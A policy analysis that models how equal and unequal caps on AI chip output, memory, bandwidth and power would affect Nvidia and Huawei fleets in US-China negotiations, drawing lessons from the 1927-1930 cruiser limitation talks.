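Of these packages, the low power cap hurts the Ascend fleet most in 2026, when it removes more than half of Huawei's output. By 2028 a low memory cap hurts it slightly more, because Huawei plans to put much more memory in each chip. The Nvidia fleet loses most under the last package in both years because of the low arithmetic cap.

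The effects of the second package change most over time. Its memory cap starts to bind Huawei by 2028, and Nvidia's lead grows from 1.6 times to nine times without any change to the agreement.

The last package comes closest to making the two fleets equal, with a ratio of 1.3 in 2026 and almost 3 in 2028. A lower arithmetic cap would bring them closer still. If it were 350,000 H100e, with the same limits on memory and power, both fleets could just reach it in 2028.

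Adding a cap on total link bandwidth could undo this. With a limit of 500,000 terabytes per second, the Ascend fleet would be held to about 0.36 million H100e under the last package in 2026, less than half of what it could otherwise add. The Nvidia fleet would still reach its 1 million H100e, because it needs only about 300,000 terabytes per second. In 2028 the bandwidth cap would not affect either fleet, since Huawei would run out of memory first. So a cap that sounds equal for both sides could constrain only China, and only for a year or two.

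### Changing the uncertain inputs

High equal caps restrict the United States but not China, and none of the four packages leaves China with more computing power than the United States. Both results hold for every plausible change to the inputs tried here. The size of the gap in computing power is much less certain, as is which cap the Ascend fleet reaches first.

If Chinese HBM production in 2028 were half or twice the forecast, the binding cap would not change in any of the four packages. Under the high caps, Huawei would reach the HBM limit only if supply were about 3.5 times the forecast. Supply exceeds that level only in Epoch AI's extreme smuggling scenario.

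Huawei's designs might also improve faster than the table assumes. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, report that the company showed an accelerated chip roadmap in September. If its 2028 chips did twice as much arithmetic with the same memory, the Ascend fleet could reach 0.7 million H100e under a cap of 100 petabytes, instead of 0.35 million. Memory would still bind, but Nvidia's lead would fall from nine times to less than five.

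The power figures are least reliable for the last package in 2026, where Huawei's output would need 2.3 gigawatts at the rated values and the cap is 2. If real machines drew 15% less than their ratings, no cap would bind and Huawei could build its full planned Ascend fleet. In 2028, the Ascend 960's unknown power use affects only the package with a 1-gigawatt cap, which would allow between 0.3 and 0.6 million H100e.

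The amount of memory in Rubin Ultra has a much larger effect. With 100 petabytes in 2028, its fleet could get about 5 million H100e if Nvidia gives each chip 192 gigabytes, but slightly less than 1 million if each chip gets a terabyte.

The same uncertainty affects the freeze. If Rubin Ultra had a terabyte of memory but no extra speed, Nvidia's expected supply of HBM would support only about 30 million H100e in 2028. Freezing production at 23 million would then cut Nvidia's output by less than a quarter, instead of 77%. Nvidia would still lose far more than Huawei in absolute terms.

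Nvidia may also fall short of its 2028 forecast for lack of electricity. At Vera Rubin's efficiency, 100 million H100e would need about 31 gigawatts for computing equipment alone, more than half the data-centre capacity that Everlyn and colleagues count in the United States today. If Nvidia's customers could connect only 15 gigawatts in 2028, they could use about 48 million H100e. A cap of 5 million would then cut Nvidia's usable output by 90% instead of 95%, so the conclusion would hardly change.

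Nvidia chips in China make the biggest difference when caps are low. Suppose China could buy the 850,000 H200s in CNAS's estimate. They would need about 120 petabytes of HBM, so the 100-petabyte cap would then bind China in 2026. China's best response would be to use the full 100 petabytes on about 710,000 H200s and add the 950PRs, which don't count toward the cap. That would give it about 1.1 million H100e, compared with the 0.88 million Huawei would supply alone.

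Under the 1-gigawatt cap, imports would help even more. An H200 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so China could run roughly 710,000 of them. They would provide almost twice the computing power of the Ascend fleet on the same electricity.

Under all the low caps, China could buy 700,000 H200s and build enough 950PRs to add 300,000 H100e. This mix would need about 99 petabytes of HBM and 2 gigawatts of power, so it would just fit under the caps. China would then reach the full million H100e and match the United States, but only if the United States kept selling it H200s.

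## What Washington and Beijing would each ask for

In a negotiation over hardware caps, Washington would probably ask for equal percentage cuts or a freeze, and Beijing for equal national totals, counted in operations per second. Neither government has published such a position. These are inferences from the calculations above, and they assume that each government wants its country to have plenty of computing power, both in absolute terms and relative to the other.

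### Deriving the demands

For each kind of equal cap on yearly additions, the table shows the level below which the cap starts to reduce Huawei's output. It also shows Nvidia's lead in new computing power once the cap binds both fleets. Without caps, Nvidia's new computing power is 26 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times Huawei's in 2028.

| Equal cap on | Reduces Huawei's output below, 2026 | Same, 2028 | Nvidia's lead, 2026 | Nvidia's lead, 2028 |
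|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.88 million H100e | 1 million H100e | none | none |
| HBM only | 86 PB | 285 PB | 1.4 times | 9 times |
| All memory on AI chips | 182 PB | 285 PB | 3 times | 9 times |
| Total link bandwidth | 1.2 million TB/s | 1.1 million TB/s | about 5 times | about 5 times |
| Power | 2.3 GW | 2.5 GW | 5 times | 8 times |

Every equal cap that binds both fleets shrinks the American lead, so percentage cuts would suit Washington much better. If each company halved its 2026 output, Nvidia would keep 11.5 million H100e and Huawei 0.44 million. An equal power cap of 1 gigawatt would leave Huawei with nearly as much, 0.38 million, but Nvidia with only 1.9 million. A freeze on yearly output would hold the American lead at 26 times, but Washington would give up the further growth that Epoch AI forecasts.

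A cap on arithmetic would suit Beijing best, because the two fleets would be equal if both reached the limit. The level of the caps matters even more than what they limit. The package with every cap set high would not reduce Huawei's output in either year, but it would cut most of Nvidia's in both.

Adding the results for single chips and networks gives a fuller list for each side.

| | Washington would ask for | Beijing would ask for |
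|---|---|---|
| Basis | Equal percentage cuts, or a freeze that leaves out chips with foreign HBM | Equal national totals |
| Total arithmetic | A high cap, counted at 16 bits | A cap of a few million H100e, counted at 4 bits |
| Arithmetic per chip | No limit, or one above Rubin's 140,000 TPP | A limit of about 33,000 TPP |
| Memory | A low cap on all memory, in gigabytes | A cap on HBM only, above China's supply |
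| Scale-up domains | A limit on the number of chips | No limit, or one in H100e |
| Optical links | A cap in terabits per second | No cap |
| Power | 1 or 2 GW a year | 5 GW a year or more |

The 33,000 TPP figure comes from Huawei's roadmap. If Huawei doubles its chips' speed twice by late 2028, as it plans, the Ascend 970 will have a TPP of 32,000. Nvidia's B300 already has 36,000. A limit of 33,000 would therefore ban the B300 and every later Nvidia chip while allowing every Huawei chip until the stacked designs of 2030.

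A limit of 10,000 chips per domain would allow Google's 9,216-chip pods but rule out the 15,488-chip Atlas 960 that Huawei announced in 2025. A limit of 1,024 would rule out more of Huawei's planned systems, but also Google's pods.

### The arguments for Washington's list

Washington could defend a power cap on environmental grounds and add that satellites can check it without anyone entering a building. Beijing would answer that Huawei's machines are inefficient largely because American export controls keep the best lithography equipment out of China, so a power cap would penalise China a second time. It could also point out that most of China's new generating capacity is solar and wind.

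The argument for counting all memory is that an HBM-only rule would probably miss the 950PR. Beijing's best reply is that gigabytes of slow memory don't help much with generating answers, so a rule meant to limit what AI systems can do should count bandwidth. Counting bandwidth would also shrink Nvidia's lead under the cap in 2028.

The safety argument for limiting domain size is that large groups of closely linked chips are well suited to training the largest models. The Chinese reply is strong, because a limit on the number of chips per domain would allow Nvidia's Rubin rack but might ban the weaker 1,024-chip Atlas 950.

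American negotiators would present percentage cuts as an equal sacrifice and a freeze as the simplest rule. Beijing would say that both make the present inequality permanent, and a Chinese government could hardly defend such a settlement at home as fair.

Washington could also defend its refusal to limit individual chips on environmental grounds, since newer chips do more work per unit of electricity. But dense chips are easier to hide, because more computing power fits into a site too small for satellites to find. If Washington supports power caps because they are easy to check, it would have trouble justifying its opposition to a per-chip limit that would make hidden sites less useful.

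### The arguments for Beijing's list

Equal totals are easy to explain, and Beijing could propose measuring them in TPP, the unit used in American export law. Washington would reply that a cap of 5 million H100e would not constrain a country that can make less than 1 million, and that nobody can verify total operations from outside. Inspectors would need a complete list of chips, including smuggled ones, and the right to visit sites to check it.

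Beijing could use the point about hidden sites to argue for a per-chip limit. Washington would answer that the limit would make everyone use more electricity for the same computing, and that companies would comply by splitting their chip packages into smaller ones.

Beijing would argue that a generous power allowance is fair because China has to use older manufacturing processes, which produce less efficient chips. Washington would object that China could get far more computing power from the same allowance by running efficient chips, whether smuggled, imported or designed later in China. Five gigawatts would support about 1.9 million H100e of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026, but more than 9 million H100e of Nvidia's mix of chips.

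Beijing could argue that counting optical modules would soon become meaningless, since Huawei's near-packaged design already needs far fewer parts. Washington could accept that and count terabits instead, so Beijing would prefer to keep optics out of the agreement.

### What American export rules show

The United States already limits AI hardware in one direction by requiring licences for sales to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on H200-class chips, officials review applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000, about 1.3 H100e, and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. If the chip reaches either limit, they start from a presumption of denial.

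The rule also caps shipments of a product to China at half of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers, and it bars sales that would delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm each shipment's specifications, and may do so by testing a sample.

The volume limit is evidence that Washington wants a ratio rather than parity. The Bureau's stated reason is "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". The rule fits less well with the idea that Washington's instinct is to restrict power and memory capacity, because it restricts throughput and memory bandwidth instead. One explanation is that the rule applies only to what China buys, so the officials who wrote it didn't have to worry about how a throughput limit would affect American fleets, as they would with a mutual cap.

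Beijing could use the same numbers to propose that both countries limit each chip to 21,000 TPP, arguing that Washington already treats this level as safe enough to sell to a rival. This cap would ban the B300 and Rubin everywhere but allow the Ascend 950 and the planned 960. Beijing would have to leave out the bandwidth limit, though, because the Ascend 960DT is supposed to have 9,600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth.

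The paperwork also matters for verification because applicants must report each chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, in-package memory capacity and peak power. American officials therefore already collect per-chip figures for all four properties that an agreement might cap. The paperwork uses the term DRAM, which covers slower types as well as HBM, so Washington has most of the wording it would need for a cap on all memory. However, the capacity figure could still leave out memory mounted outside the package.

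The second rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a significant volume of computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold for a significant volume at a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several that work as one.

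The threshold is about 760 H100e, or 333 B300s at 8 bits. One rack of 72 Rubin chips stays under it, and two racks exceed it. It is tiny next to the estimated 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rented abroad in 2026. Data centres that already serve these companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report their shipments. And it makes it harder for foreign factories to show that chips they produce for designers in restricted countries fall outside the controls. That keeps China's supply limit low, and this limit would constrain China more than any cap set above it.

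The November rule assigns computing power to the country where the user has its headquarters. If American negotiators proposed the same method for an agreement, the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would count toward China's total, and those may amount to more than Huawei makes in a year. Beijing would want to count only chips located in China.

### What China's conduct shows

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted the United States to ease its controls on HBM as part of a trade deal. This is consistent with the calculations, since memory limits Huawei's output. However, the newspaper was describing private conversations, not a published Chinese demand.

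*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS after the leaders met in May, similarly concludes that Beijing wanted to head off new American tariffs and export controls and to gain time. By this account, Beijing was trying to raise its own supply limit, or at least stop it from falling. There is much less evidence that it wants caps on American fleets.

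China's treatment of finished chips is harder to explain. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Chinese customs blocked the chips. By July, an American trade official said very few had arrived.

Ten companies with 75,000 chips each would have had 750,000 H100e, or 85% of Huawei's expected 2026 output. The chips would also have carried about 106 petabytes of HBM, more than all the HBM in that output. A government that only wanted more computing power now would have let the chips in. Officials had earlier discouraged purchases of the weaker H20 as well, partly through energy-efficiency standards.

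US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's wish to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. That would explain why China treats imported HBM and H200s differently, since the HBM helps Huawei make its Ascend chips while the H200s compete with them.

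If this is right, the assumption behind Beijing's list needs correcting. Beijing seems willing to give up computing power today to build an industry that could supply more later. It would then value HBM above finished chips, and it would be wary of the per-chip limit, which helps it now but could block Huawei's later designs. It would also be unlikely to rely on H200s to reach parity under low caps, although that is the only way China matches the United States in the calculations.

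### What the 2026 summits produced

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In May, according to Stan, they discussed AI safety and signed nothing, and the US Trade Representative said chip export controls hadn't come up.

The September meeting in Washington produced more. The White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the fact sheet did not define "incident". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened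 at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the leaders left unresolved.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on overseas data centres took effect. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the outcome as "minimum guardrails", a phrase that doesn't appear in the Chinese account.

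The reported results of the September and November summits did not include limits on chips, memory, networks or power. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business. Officials could discuss hardware through the dialogue and the incident channel, but neither has a known mandate for it so far.

### Why either side might refuse

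The American lead is the most obvious obstacle, because a government so far ahead has little reason to accept an equal total. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance".

Scher and colleagues, who want to halt the most dangerous AI development, concede that their draft agreement would give up the American lead, but they think the danger justifies it. They also estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If so, America's models are only slightly ahead despite its huge lead in hardware. An American government might therefore one day decide that the hardware lead is worth trading, though the current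 one shows no sign of doing so.

China has the opposite problem, because an agreement could lock it into second place. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed an AI industry proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering, even though high equal caps would not have required China to give anything up. Beijing may fear inspections, or expect that any real agreement would start from each country's current holdings.

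Whether a freeze would hurt China depends on whether China would otherwise catch up or fall further behind. The two governments could sign a freeze without agreeing on that forecast, and a deal could even be easiest to reach if each government feared the other's progress more than it trusted its own.

Speaking of what "Washington" wants is also a simplification. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the official announcement of the November rule, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, although the Bureau is part of the Commerce Department. Commerce had resisted the restrictions for some time, according to CNN's sources, cited in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Trump acknowledged that the Treasury and Commerce secretaries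 disagreed and said he understood both sides. Commerce still has the power to enforce the rule, so it will largely determine how well the rule works, despite not having wanted it.

Companies would also press their governments for different terms. Google would oppose a limit on domain size, Nvidia would oppose a per-chip limit, and American cloud companies short of electricity would oppose a power cap. In China, Huawei gains when customs officers stop H200s, while Alibaba and ByteDance lose chips they were cleared to buy. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad would want a cap to cover only chips inside China.

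New chip designs can also make the same cap far more favourable to one side within two years, as the HBM calculations showed. The figures in a treaty could easily be out of date before the two sides finish negotiating it.

A review every year or two would help. Scher and colleagues allow for changes to their training thresholds after the agreement takes effect. But each review would also be a new negotiation, and the side that new hardware favoured would have no reason to hurry. Probably the best neutral argument for Beijing's preferred measure, a cap on total throughput, is that it is less exposed to this problem, because an operation counts the same whichever company's chip performs it. Disputes over number formats would remain.

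### Trades that could help both

Given these calculations, negotiators could look for limits that would greatly reduce one country's computing power but barely affect the other's. A country with slack under a cap can allow the other a higher one without losing any computing power of its own, and can ask for something it needs in return.

The easiest trade would be for Washington to drop its demand for a limit on domain size and for Beijing to drop its demand for a limit on each chip. Nvidia could then keep its dense chips, and Huawei and Google could keep their large pods. The agreement would lose little as long as it still capped national totals.

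A more ambitious trade would exchange HBM for a cap on throughput. Suppose that in 2028 China agreed to add at most 2 million H100e a year and the United States at most 20 million. Huawei would need about 570 petabytes of HBM to reach its limit, twice what Chinese factories are likely to supply. Washington would license the sale of the other 285 petabytes. Suppliers would have plenty to sell because the American cap would reduce Nvidia's needs to about 620 petabytes, from 3,100 at its forecast output.

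Huawei's output would double, and Nvidia's lead would be 10 times instead of 100. In return, China would give up growth beyond 2 million H100e a year, which could be a large sacrifice if Epoch AI's optimistic forecast of 12 to 18 million by 2030 came true. This is a bad deal for the United States if it cares only about its lead. It makes sense only if Washington wants to slow AI development anyway and needs China to take part.

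Washington might prefer to offer HBM in exchange for a Chinese cap alone. Beijing could accept, use the HBM while Chinese factories were still learning to make it, and leave the agreement once they could. Licensing the HBM year by year would reduce that risk at first, but American leverage would shrink as Chinese production grew.

Washington could offer Beijing a larger power allowance in exchange for inspections. Under an equal throughput cap, the Ascend fleet would need about five times as much electricity as the Nvidia fleet. Washington could grant the extra power without hurting its own fleet, but it would worry that China might hide efficient chips among declared Ascend machines. It could therefore insist that inspectors compare the chips on site with China's list. The extra power would be of little use to Beijing unless the memory allowance also rose, because the Ascend fleet would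 otherwise soon run out of HBM.

The November rule provides for case-by-case licences, so Washington could also approve some of the rented overseas computing it now restricts if Beijing agreed to count it toward China's total. Chinese companies would get licensed access to chips they already use, and American officials would get a better record of who uses them.

H200s would probably buy Washington very little. It has already offered them, and China has turned most of them away.

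## How naval powers bargained over unlike cruiser fleets

Governments have negotiated limits on unlike fleets before. Britain wanted many small cruisers, while the United States wanted fewer large ones. In 1927 the two countries and Japan tried to agree on one tonnage limit for all cruisers and failed. In 1929 the Americans proposed a formula for comparing the two kinds of ship, and the talks that followed narrowed the gap without closing it. The three countries settled the dispute in a 1930 treaty that set separate totals for large and small cruisers, different for each country.

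Cruisers were fast warships, smaller than battleships. Britain used them to guard trade routes around the world, so it cared most about having enough of them and was satisfied with 6-inch guns. The United States had few bases abroad, so its navy wanted large cruisers with a long range and 8-inch guns.

The earlier Washington treaty of 1922 had set a 5:5:3 ratio for British, American and Japanese battleships. It limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. Navies responded by building cruisers up to those limits. *Time* magazine reported in June 1927 that the rule had produced a new type of cruiser costing about $10 million. That year the British Empire was building 13 of them, Japan was building or planning eight, and the United States had started two (Braisted, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones, and Naval Arms Limitation*, 1991).

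### Why one tonnage limit failed in 1927

The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva in June 1927. The Americans proposed limiting total cruiser tonnage to 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 tons for Japan. The British wanted to apply the 5:5:3 ratio only to heavy cruisers, which carried 8-inch guns, and to limit each new light cruiser to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. Fanning (1994) reports in *Peace and Disarmament* that the British asked for 70 cruisers, 15 of them heavy.

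Those 70 ships would come to 562,500 tons at the maximum sizes. The Americans eventually raised their offer to 400,000 tons. With 15 heavy cruisers, Britain would then have had 250,000 tons left, enough for 33 light cruisers of 7,500 tons. It would have been 22 ships short. A limit of about 600,000 tons would have suited Britain, but the United States would have needed 60 of the largest cruisers to match it, and Congress was unlikely to pay for them.

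Admiral Jellicoe, a British delegate, tried to show why Britain needed 70 cruisers. He said a fleet needed five cruisers for every three battleships, so Britain's 15 battleships needed 25. That left 45 to protect trade, of which 12 would be refuelling or under repair at any time. The other 33 had to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, about one ship for every 2,500 miles. Fanning points out that these figures undermined Jellicoe's case, because they implied that even 70 cruisers couldn't protect the routes.

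The Americans had good reason to resist a rule that favoured 6-inch guns, because Britain had five times as many large merchant ships as the United States that it could convert into cruisers. Armed merchant ships could carry 6-inch guns but not 8-inch ones, so they would be more useful if every new warship had 6-inch guns. *Time* reported the American objection that a 7,500-ton limit would turn more than 40 fast British steamers into potential cruisers.

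British and Japanese delegates then worked out a compromise. It allowed Britain and the United States 500,000 tons each of cruisers, destroyers and similar surface ships, and Japan 325,000 tons. Within those totals, Britain and the United States could each have up to 12 heavy cruisers, and Japan up to eight. The American delegates advised Washington to reject it. The British Cabinet called its own delegates home and insisted on 6-inch guns for all the smaller cruisers. The conference ended on 4 August without a treaty.

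Besides the difference between the fleets, Fanning blames the failure on President Coolidge and the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, who didn't want an agreement enough to overrule their admirals. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* reports that the governments concluded afterwards that technical specialists should only advise. The British had already proposed separate rules for heavy and light cruisers in 1927, so the idea behind the later settlement was available at Geneva.

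### The yardstick of 1929

In February 1929 Congress approved 15 more heavy cruisers, bringing the United States to 33 cruisers built, under construction or authorised, 23 of them heavy. That month Admiral Hilary Jones, the American navy's leading authority on arms limitation, suggested a formula for valuing light cruisers against heavy ones. Hugh Gibson, who had led the American delegation at Geneva, publicly proposed such a formula in April, and it became known as the yardstick.

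Henry Stimson, the new secretary of state, set out its elements in a July telegram to the American ambassador in London, Charles Dawes, published in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929). The yardstick would consider displacement, guns and age. Stimson left out speed and armour because he thought they depended on the other factors, and he didn't expect "a mathematical nicety". In a later telegram published by the U.S. State Department, he proposed a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard. Other cruisers would count for less, depending on their guns and age. The simplest way to write this is:

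equivalent tonnage = displacement × gun factor × age factor

The two governments still had to agree on the factors. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because sailors could load it by hand and fire it faster, and because he thought it was just as effective at normal battle ranges. He put a cruiser's value at the end of its 20-year life at 60% of the original, while the General Board, the navy's advisory group of senior officers, put it at 50%. A 20-year-old light cruiser of 5,000 tons would count as 2,880 tons with Jones's factors, or 2,400 if the Board's age factor replaced his.

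Jones, an American admiral, had championed the 8-inch gun, but his high rating of the 6-inch gun served American interests. The two countries had agreed that their fleets should be equal in strength, so a high value for light cruisers made the British fleet look stronger and let the United States claim more ships to match it. Jones may also have believed his own figure. Britain had the opposite interest. *Reduction of Sea Power*, a newspaper report from August 1929, described a plan to give a low value to cruisers that mainly policed the seas, which would have let Britain keep more of them.

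The British navy based its case mostly on what it needed. Gibson wrote, in a letter included in Dawes's *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State*, that the British believed they had an "absolute need" for a certain minimum of cruisers, whatever the United States had. This argument also favoured Britain, which had longer trade routes to protect than any other country.

The General Board disliked the yardstick because its factors were subjective. The Americans didn't tell the British which values they were using, and Stimson later recalled that Jones had called the yardstick camouflage. But it still gave both governments a way to describe unequal fleets as equal, which made compromise easier for politicians.

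The new British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, was also more willing to compromise than Baldwin had been. According to Gibson, MacDonald and his navy minister ruled out war with the United States and said they didn't mind how far the Americans led in heavy cruisers. Dawes was less sure they didn't mind, because when he suggested 18 or more heavy cruisers for the United States, the navy minister objected at once, with MacDonald's encouragement.

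By September the British had come down from 70 cruisers to 50, including 15 heavy ones, for a total of 339,000 tons. MacDonald would accept 18 American heavy cruisers, but the General Board wanted 21 and held to that number after a long argument with President Hoover. MacDonald feared that with more than 18, Japan would ask for more cruisers than Britain, Australia and New Zealand could accept.

The British suggested building the three disputed ships at 10,000 tons but with 6-inch guns. The American navy saw no advantage in that, Stimson explained in a September telegram published by the U.S. State Department. In November Dawes put the gap at 30,000 tons of cruisers, according to the Hawera Star's *Naval Parity* (1929). That was the tonnage of three large cruisers, or just over 1% of the total of 2.4 million tons.

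### What the 1930 treaty settled

The conference opened in London in January 1930. Hoover's delegates gave up the three extra heavy cruisers, and in return their plan doubled the allowance for new American light cruisers, from 35,000 to 70,000 tons. Jones objected, but Stimson preferred the advice of another admiral, William Pratt.

NavWeaps' text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the final limits. The treaty classed cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches as heavy and all others as light.

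| Limit at the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Heavy cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| All cruisers, tons | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

The last row is a sum. The United States got 33,200 more tons of heavy cruisers than Britain but 48,700 fewer tons of light cruisers.

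The treaty also let the United States give up as many as three of its 18 permitted heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. Negotiators probably chose this figure to match Britain's total tonnage. If the United States exchanged all three, it would have 15 heavy cruisers and 338,998 tons of cruisers in total, compared with Britain's 15 and 339,000. Negotiators could have divided the tonnage needed to match Britain by three, without agreeing on the fighting value of any ship.

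Whether the limits gave the two navies equal strength depends on how much a ton of light cruiser is worth compared with a ton of heavy cruiser. The table applies three values for this relative worth to the treaty totals, without adjusting for the ships' age.

| Value of a light ton | United States | British Commonwealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (Jones's gun factor) | 317,800 | 331,300 |
| 0.68 | 277,600 | 277,500 |
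| 0.50 | 251,800 | 242,900 |

With Jones's factor, Britain came out 4% ahead. An American who thought light cruisers only half as useful could say the United States had won, so both governments could defend the treaty at home.

Japan's terms depended on when American ships were completed as well as on total tonnage. The treaty allowed Japan 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and 70% in light cruisers. The United States also agreed not to complete its sixteenth heavy cruiser before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. For most of the treaty's life, a Japanese heavy cruiser fleet built to its limit would therefore have 72% of the tonnage of the 15 American ships in service.

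The treaty let countries move up to 10% of an allowance between light cruisers and destroyers, but not into heavy cruisers. Diplomatic notes confirmed that a new ship could replace an old one only in the same class. Each country had to report a new ship's size and largest gun within a month of starting it, and again within a month of finishing it. If a country outside the cruiser limits, such as France or Italy, built ships that threatened one of the three, the threatened country could raise its limit, and the other two could raise theirs in proportion.

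### What happened afterwards

The Senate approved the treaty even though every member of the General Board testified against it. Braisted thinks the treaty helped the American navy, because Japan had to stop or sharply cut its building while the United States caught up. Pratt had supported the terms partly because he doubted that Congress would pay for a larger lead over Japan by 1936.

The treaty limits became building targets. In 1934 Congress passed the Vinson–Trammell Act, which authorised the navy to build up to them. Designers also took advantage of the treaty definitions. Naval Gazing (2019) notes that light cruisers could still be as large as 10,000 tons, and the American navy built USS Brooklyn close to that size with 6-inch guns, the combination it had rejected in 1929. Japan built four large light cruisers with 6.1-inch guns and replaced these with 8-inch guns after leaving the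 treaty system.

Japan's delegates walked out of the next London conference on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders weren't alarmed, because they expected to win any naval race. The 1930 limits expired at the end of 1936. The settlement had made the cruiser fleets comparable for six years, but it couldn't stop a country from leaving once it wanted a larger navy.

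### What carries over to AI chips

Each side in the naval talks promoted the measure that restricted it least, and Washington and Beijing are likely to do the same. A 16-bit count would understate the strength of Nvidia's Rubin, just as a low value for light cruisers would have understated the strength of the British fleet. A cap on HBM alone would similarly undercount Huawei's fleet. Negotiators should therefore expect to argue over the weights in any single conversion formula.

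Unequal sublimits could avoid that argument. For the trade of HBM for a throughput cap described earlier, a treaty could simply list what each fleet would need in 2028:

| Yearly limit | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 million H100e | 20 million H100e |
| HBM | 570 PB | 620 PB |
| Power | 5 GW | 6.2 GW |

China and the United States could sign this without agreeing how many Ascend chips equal one Rubin. They would still have to accept the ten-to-one ratio in the first row, which is a much harder political problem than the dispute over three cruisers. Britain and the United States had agreed on equal strength before they settled the details. MacDonald could also tolerate an American lead in heavy cruisers because he ruled out war with the United States, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing rules out war with the other.

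The cruiser definitions also suggest how companies would respond to a dividing line between strong and weak chips. If an agreement put the line at 16,000 TPP, both Nvidia and Huawei would have reason to design chips just below it, with as much memory and bandwidth as the rules allowed.

AI fleets change much faster than cruiser fleets did, though. The treaty set the normal life of a new cruiser at 20 years, so negotiators in 1930 could predict the fleets of 1936 fairly well. At the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, the computing power of newly sold chips would grow more than 240-fold over six years. Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM could more than triple by 2028, so a clause that let a country trade memory for arithmetic would need a new exchange rate almost every year.

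Ships were also much easier to count than AI chips. The treaty allowed 45 heavy cruisers in total, and foreign observers could see them in port. Chips can be smuggled, and the high and low estimates of the computing power smuggled into China differ more than fivefold. Measuring ships still caused trouble. At Geneva the Americans learned that the British had used a different definition of a ton, and that Britain's battleships came to about 604,000 tons by the treaty's own measure, enough to move the 5:5:3 ratio closer to 6:5:3.
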